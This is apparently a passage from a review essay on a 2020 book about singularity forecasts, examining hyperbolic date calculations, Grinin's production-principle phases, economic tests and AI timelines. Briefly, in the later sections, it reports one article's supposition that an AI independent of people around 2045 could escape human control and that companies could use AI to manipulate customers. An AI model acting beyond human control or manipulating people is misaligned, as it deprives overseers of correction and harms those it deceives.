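For the period before humans existed, it would help to fix the criterion for identifying transitions in advance. Robert Aunger, whose work Sandberg reviews, looked for new ways of controlling the flow of energy. He too found that the gaps between transitions shrank according to a power law, but the gaps had stopped shrinking over the past century, which he took as evidence against a technological singularity.

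### Whether the dates follow the calendar

If the singularity is an effect of where a list ends, its calculated date should stay close to the time when someone made the list. Korotayev and Sandberg between them report these calculations:

| First presented or published | Author | Data | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | Henry Adams | Human history | 1921 or 2025 |
| 1960 | Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 2026 |
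| 1976 | Rein Taagepera | World economic output | 2005 |
| 2001 | Sergey Grinchenko | Turning points in evolution | 1981 |
| 2001 | Laurent Nottale and colleagues | Western economic crises | About 2080 |
| 2002 | Gerald Hawkins | Five "mindsteps" in human thought | 2053 |
| 2003 | Alexander Panov | Panov's list | 2004 |
| 2018 | Andrey Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| 2018 | Andrey Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |

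The singularity dates do not simply track when they were published. Grinchenko's date was 20 years in the past when he published it. Panov's list gives 2004 with his own method and 2027 with Korotayev's, so the method alone can move the date by 23 years.

The long evolutionary lists span billions of years, yet the singularity dates calculated from them all fall within about three decades of when the lists were compiled. Either a bias towards recent events or a real singularity in our time would produce this pattern. Lists from earlier periods could help distinguish the two explanations, but Adams's calculation gives evidence for both. His date of 1921 was just ahead of his own time, which fits a bias, while his date of 2025 is, as Korotayev notes, close to Korotayev's own result, which fits a real singularity.

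The exact singularity year also depends heavily on the last entry in Panov's list. With a numerator of 1.9, the 41-year gap after 1950 gives 2028, but it would have given 2047 if Panov had ended the gap in 2001 instead of 1991. The gap after 1835 gives 2054, and the one after 1500 gives 2137. The extinction of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago, happened too long ago to help decide between 2004 and 2029.

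### Reviews and later use

Harper's favorable review, apparently the only full one, came out in the *Journal of Globalization Studies* in May 2020, four months after the book. Harper places the book among the serious scholarship on a subject that also attracts fiction and vague speculation. He calls the conclusion very even-handed and thinks informed general readers can follow all of the chapters, although the authors wrote for specialists.

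Harper approaches the dispute between Snooks and the other modellers by following the social scientist Scott Page, who recommends building many models because every model is incomplete. He therefore advises reading both chapters in Part II to learn from each. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether a singularity date exists. Harper also accepts that Korotayev's chapter on perception shows that the hyperbolic pattern is real, and he does not examine how Modis and Panov chose their events.

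Harper's specific complaints concern Claudio Maccone's chapter, which models the number of species as geometric Brownian motion, a random process in which changes multiply a quantity instead of adding to it. In the standard form of this process, the average grows exponentially, so the model has no singularity date of its own. Harper admires the mathematics, which took Maccone ten years to develop, but objects that the entropy measure ignores adaptation.

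Harper also disputes Maccone's figure of about 4,000 living genera (groups of related species), give or take 1,000. He puts the number above 500,000. His objection to Maccone's treatment of mass extinctions as random is weaker. He replies that three of them, including the Devonian one, might have been predictable from the break-up of the supercontinent Pangaea, but the Devonian extinction happened before Pangaea had formed.

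The website that hosts the review has ties to the editors' circle. It also carries Korotayev and LePoire's summary of the book and Dobrolyubov's article. Uchitel, the Volgograd publishing house with which Leonid Grinin is affiliated, publishes another journal on the site, *Social Evolution & History*.

Some of the later work on the book's themes comes from the same group. LePoire, Korotayev and Grinin guest-edited the 2024 special issue, and contributors to the 2020 book wrote five of the issue's 13 signed pieces, not counting the introduction. The guest editors write that the same group within their complexity project peer-reviewed most of the papers. The other authors bring in ideas from outside the book, but these come largely from people already working on Big History.

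## The futures the contributors forecast and the record since 2020

The book's most detailed forecast is in *Dynamics of Technological Growth Rate and the Forthcoming Singularity* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020). The paper forecasts that technological growth will speed up between the 2030s and the 2070s, then slow down around the end of the century. It bases these dates on Leonid Grinin's four production principles, which cover the last 40,000 years.

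### Forecasting by phases

Each production principle has six phases. A new way of producing things appears in a few places, spreads, matures, reaches most of the world, comes to dominate, and gives rise to inventions that belong to the next principle. The authors count the start of each phase as one transition. Korotayev gave the length of each principle in a 2020 interview with IQ.HSE, a website of the Higher School of Economics.

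| Production principle | Length in years |
|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | 30,000 |
| Agrarian | 9,400 |
| Industrial | 525 |
| Scientific-cybernetic (from 1955) | 135 to 160, forecast |

The forecast assumes that the phases keep roughly the same proportions while the principles get shorter. A companion article, *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, explains the method. The first three hunter-gatherer phases lasted 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000 years. The first cybernetic phase ran from 1955 to about 1995, or 40 years. Proportionally, the second phase would last 32 years and the third 20, so new phases would begin in 2027 and 2047. The article uses all three earlier principles and arrives at about 2030 and 2055.

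They call the stability of these proportions surprising and say it cannot be accidental. In all four principles, the first phase takes up 28 to 33 per cent of the total. However, the fourth principle cannot test the rule, because the authors used the rule to forecast most of its length. The remaining evidence is three completed cycles, whose boundaries the authors chose themselves and in some cases call approximate.

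They expect "self-regulating systems" that work without human intervention to spread widely in the phase that starts around 2030. They expect medicine to lead, joined by additive manufacturing (such as 3D printing), nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognitive technology.

### How ageing drives progress and then slows it

The authors expect medicine to lead because the world's population is ageing. A growing number of old people, many of them educated and fairly well off, will want to stay healthy. Governments will want them to keep working, because labour will be short and pensions expensive. Pension funds and health budgets will provide money to invest. Labour shortages will also increase demand for robots, including in elderly care.

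They expect ageing to have the opposite effect towards the end of the century, when it will have reached the countries that are still young today and the world's population will have stopped growing. They argue that older people learn new skills more slowly and have less desire for new products. With fewer children to provide for and fewer careers to build, people will also have less reason to pursue growth. They think the present economic model, which depends on ever-rising consumption, may give way to one based more on quality and durability.

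Their main example of the later effect is Japan, where an ageing population saves rather than spends and the economy has barely grown for decades. But Japan reached this point long before the date when they expect ageing to become a brake. They could answer that, as they note, Japan has continued to develop technologically without economic growth, but the example still gives little support for a change of direction in the 2070s or 2080s. Their argument would also weaken if machines took over much of the work of human researchers and workers, on which it relies.

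### Why the same method gives both 2018 and 2106

The paper turns the length of each phase into a rate, as Panov did with his transitions, and fits a hyperbola. With historical transitions alone, the curve becomes infinite in 2018. Adding the transitions the paper forecasts for later this century moves that date to 2106.

Adding transitions in 2030 and 2055 requires a later singularity date, because a curve that becomes infinite in 2018 cannot include transitions after that year. The forecast phases are also long. The first three cybernetic phases last about 40, 35 and 25 years, whereas a hyperbola with a singularity in 2018 would have required ever-shorter phases before then. The 2106 date therefore follows from the phase forecast and does not confirm it, and it will change if the phases turn out shorter or longer than expected.

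The choice of points also changes the date of the singularity. The abstract of the journal version, *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, 2020), puts it in the early 21st century, while the companion article's abstract puts it in the early 22nd. Both describe the same expected acceleration and slowdown. In the interview, Korotayev gave 2106 a margin of 20 to 30 years and said that a singularity had "already occurred in 2018".

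The size of the coming acceleration is also unclear. The companion article forecasts that technological growth will return to a hyperbolic path for some time. But Korotayev told IQ.HSE that he saw no reason for the 2030s to surpass the 1950s and 1960s, and that growth would speed up in only a few areas.

### Slowdown, crisis or a break in history

LePoire bases his forecast of a slowdown on energy and the supply of discoveries. In *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, he points out that the Industrial Revolution replaced renewable energy sources with limited ones such as fossil fuels. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, he describes his work on the history of physics, which groups discoveries since the late 16th century into topics. Each topic follows a logistic curve, and so does the whole series. Topics developed slowly in the time of Galileo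 and Newton and fastest in the early to mid-20th century, with relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics.

LePoire imagines two other histories. In one, the Earth never formed fossil fuels, and the Industrial Revolution stalls for lack of cheap energy. In the other, countries adopt advanced nuclear power soon after the Second World War, and rapid growth might continue to a higher level before reaching a limit. If he is right, the date of the slowdown depends on available resources and can't be predicted from the curve alone. He sees benefits in slower change, since societies would have more time to test new technology and repair the damage it does.

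Economists have some evidence that discoveries are getting harder to make. Rostislav Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Singularity in the Economy*, cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that, in the United States, doubling the stock of ideas halves the rate at which new ones arrive. Rich countries have needed more and more researchers just to keep technology improving at a steady pace.

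Panov also expects trouble for science, but he sees this crisis as part of a larger change, after which a "post-singular" civilisation would be able to seek contact with others in space. His forecast is harder to test than LePoire's because nobody has found another civilisation that has been through such a change.

Nazaretyan expects the break he forecasts for mid-century to be a deeper change than the rise of farming or industry. Korotayev objects to Nazaretyan's reading of Panov, whose list gives 2004 or 2027, depending on the method. Neither date supports a break around 2050. Nazaretyan could still be right about the dangers of the period, but he would need other evidence for the date.

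Tsirel, Bohan and Baker focus more on how people should prepare than on predicting a date. Cadell Last developed his forecast of a global brain in the book *Global Brain Singularity*.

### From a decelerating world to human-level AI

In the 2020 interview, Korotayev rejected the idea that progress would escape human control and pass to artificial intelligence. He said that people now live in "a decelerating world" and that the number of important patents had fallen since the 1950s and 1960s. He thought fundamental physics had peaked in the 1920s and 1930s. He also said that experts expected breakthroughs in only two or three of 12 fields of artificial intelligence and slowing growth in the rest.

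Five years later, he took a very different view of AI. He wrote *The World Is on the Edge of the Era of Technological Singularity* (*Herald of the Russian Academy of Sciences*, 2025) with Askar Akaev, a former president of Kyrgyzstan who models economic growth, and Ilya Ilyin, a dean at Moscow State University. The article puts the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 at "close to one" because those years coincide with the singularity dates from Modis's and Panov's lists.

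The three authors still describe the AI of early 2025 as narrow. They write that one system plays chess better than any champion and another diagnoses disease, but neither can do the other's task. They expect this to change soon and quote forecasts from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and Kurzweil. They also cite the Chinese model DeepSeek, which cost only about $6 million to train, as a sign that progress no longer requires huge sums.

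They do not expect human-level AI to become superintelligent within weeks or months. To reproduce and improve itself without people, it would need fully automated factories for chips, sensors and other parts, and its own supply of resources. They do not expect such factories before the mid-2030s. They adopt Kurzweil's date of about 2045 for superintelligence, which leaves humanity 15 to 20 years to influence the outcome. They call this period the "bifurcation time", a term from the Soviet scientist Nikita Moiseev.

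They see two possible paths for those years. Science and culture flourish if people lead a partnership with AI, but humanity declines if AI competes with people for work and pushes them out of social life. They also warn that even unplanned dependence on AI could weaken people's ability to think for themselves, and that companies could use AI to manipulate customers.

It is unclear how long the good path could last. The article relies on Panov's argument about symbiosis, which assumes that an AI surpassing all of humanity is impossible. Yet the article also forecasts such an AI around 2045 and says that it will then shape society as an independent force. The article calls for reliable human control but does not explain how people would keep that control once the AI is independent.

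The article also revises Korotayev's earlier account of population, in which more people make more inventions. In the new account, machines take over the work of producing information, and the human population shrinks as a result. The article starts with a formula by the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, under which world population levels off at about 11.4 billion, and adjusts it for the growing number of inventions and the work that machines will do. The revised curve peaks at 8.73 billion in 2050 and falls to 7.9 billion by 2100.

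The world has about 8.3 billion people and adds roughly 70 million a year. At that pace, the population will pass the forecast peak of 8.73 billion in the early 2030s, about two decades before the predicted date.

Korotayev has changed his mind about how soon AI will match people, but not about the long-run direction of change. The article repeats his two hyperbolas with the same constants and dates, still predicts a long-term slowdown in global evolution after 2027–2029, and rejects the unprecedented acceleration that Kurzweil expects. Its argument does not use the date of 2106.

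### Whether the matching dates mean anything

The match with 2027–2029 does not justify a probability close to one. Korotayev's singularity dates depend entirely on events up to the 1990s, so they can support a forecast of human-level AI only if something connects the curve to AI. The link in the article is a general claim that growing complexity creates problems too large for human minds and so makes AI necessary. This could explain why people build AI, but not why it should reach human level in a particular year.

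Korotayev interprets the singularity date as an inflection point, which doesn't require a major event in that year, so the match is even weaker.

There were also several dates to choose from. The technological series gives 2018 or 2106, and Panov's original method gives 2004. The quoted AI forecasts run from 2025 to 2030, so some overlap with 2027–2029 was likely.

Better evidence suggests the forecast may still prove right. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already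 speeding up research at one laboratory.

These forecasts make 2027–2029 plausible but far from certain. The progress behind them shows that the 2020 expectation of breakthroughs in two or three fields was far too cautious. The Grinin forecast holds up somewhat better. AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own resemble the self-regulating systems it expected from about 2030, although software has led so far, rather than medicine.

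### Looking for a singularity in economic data

Kapeliushnikov, a labour economist at the Higher School of Economics, studies what human-level AI would do to economic growth. He assumes someone will eventually build it. He defines an economic singularity as growth that keeps accelerating, reaching 20 to 30 per cent a year instead of today's 2 to 3 per cent. At 30 per cent, the world would be about a thousand times richer in just over 25 years.

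Kapeliushnikov argues that if such growth were near, early signs would already be visible. Before the Industrial Revolution had much effect on total output, industry was growing far faster than the rest of the economy. He sees no comparable growth in any large sector today.

He also reports six tests that the economist William Nordhaus applied to American data in 2021. Before a singularity, Nordhaus would expect to find that:

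- capital can easily replace labour;
- productivity growth is speeding up;
- capital's share of national income is rising;
- the amount of capital used in production is growing faster;
- information capital, such as computers and software, makes up a rising share of the economy;
- official figures badly understate productivity growth.

Four of the tests were clearly negative, and the other two were unclear or weakly positive. Even the positive results pointed to a singularity no earlier than the next century.

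Kapeliushnikov's main theoretical argument is Baumol's cost disease. When one part of the economy becomes much more productive, its prices fall and its share of total spending can shrink. Growth then depends increasingly on the parts that improve slowly. Suppose people need two services in fixed proportions, and each employs half the workforce. If machines fully automate one service, all its workers can move to the other, and output doubles. After that, output can grow only as fast as the service that still needs people.

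If people instead readily switch to whatever machines make cheaply, the fast-growing sector takes a rising share of spending and raises total growth. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol euphoria". Kapeliushnikov accepts that it is possible in theory, even with partial automation, but thinks people will continue to want human teachers, carers, priests and athletes.

Some economic evidence from 2026 supports him. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had stayed at 37 per cent. However, one possible early sign has become harder to dismiss. Figures from Tom's Hardware and Fortune put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025 and as much as $740 billion in 2026. This is rapid growth in a large area of investment, much like the early warning Kapeliushnikov describes, but the companies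 could be overestimating what they will earn from this spending.

Kapeliushnikov's argument is also stronger against explosive growth than against human-level AI by 2029. Nordhaus's tests predate the recent advances, and factories, laws and habits change more slowly than software. Electrification, he says, took about 70 years in the developed countries. Human-level AI could therefore arrive well before it had much effect on national income. Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev do not predict an economic explosion either, so their date for AI and Kapeliushnikov's doubts about growth could both be right.

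### The editors' later books

LePoire, Grinin and Korotayev have since edited two more Springer volumes, *Navigating Complexity in Big History* (2025) and *Complexity in Universal Evolution* (2026). According to the Higher School of Economics' publication records, both keep the contrast between a slowing cosmos and accelerating development on Earth. In the 2026 volume, Korotayev and LePoire depict this contrast as two cones joined at their bases.

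The later books also keep the idea of phase transitions, which Korotayev now uses to divide human evolution into periods. They mainly discuss how to divide Big History into periods and how to measure complexity. In the 2026 introduction, the editors acknowledge that major gaps remain in how researchers define and measure complexity.
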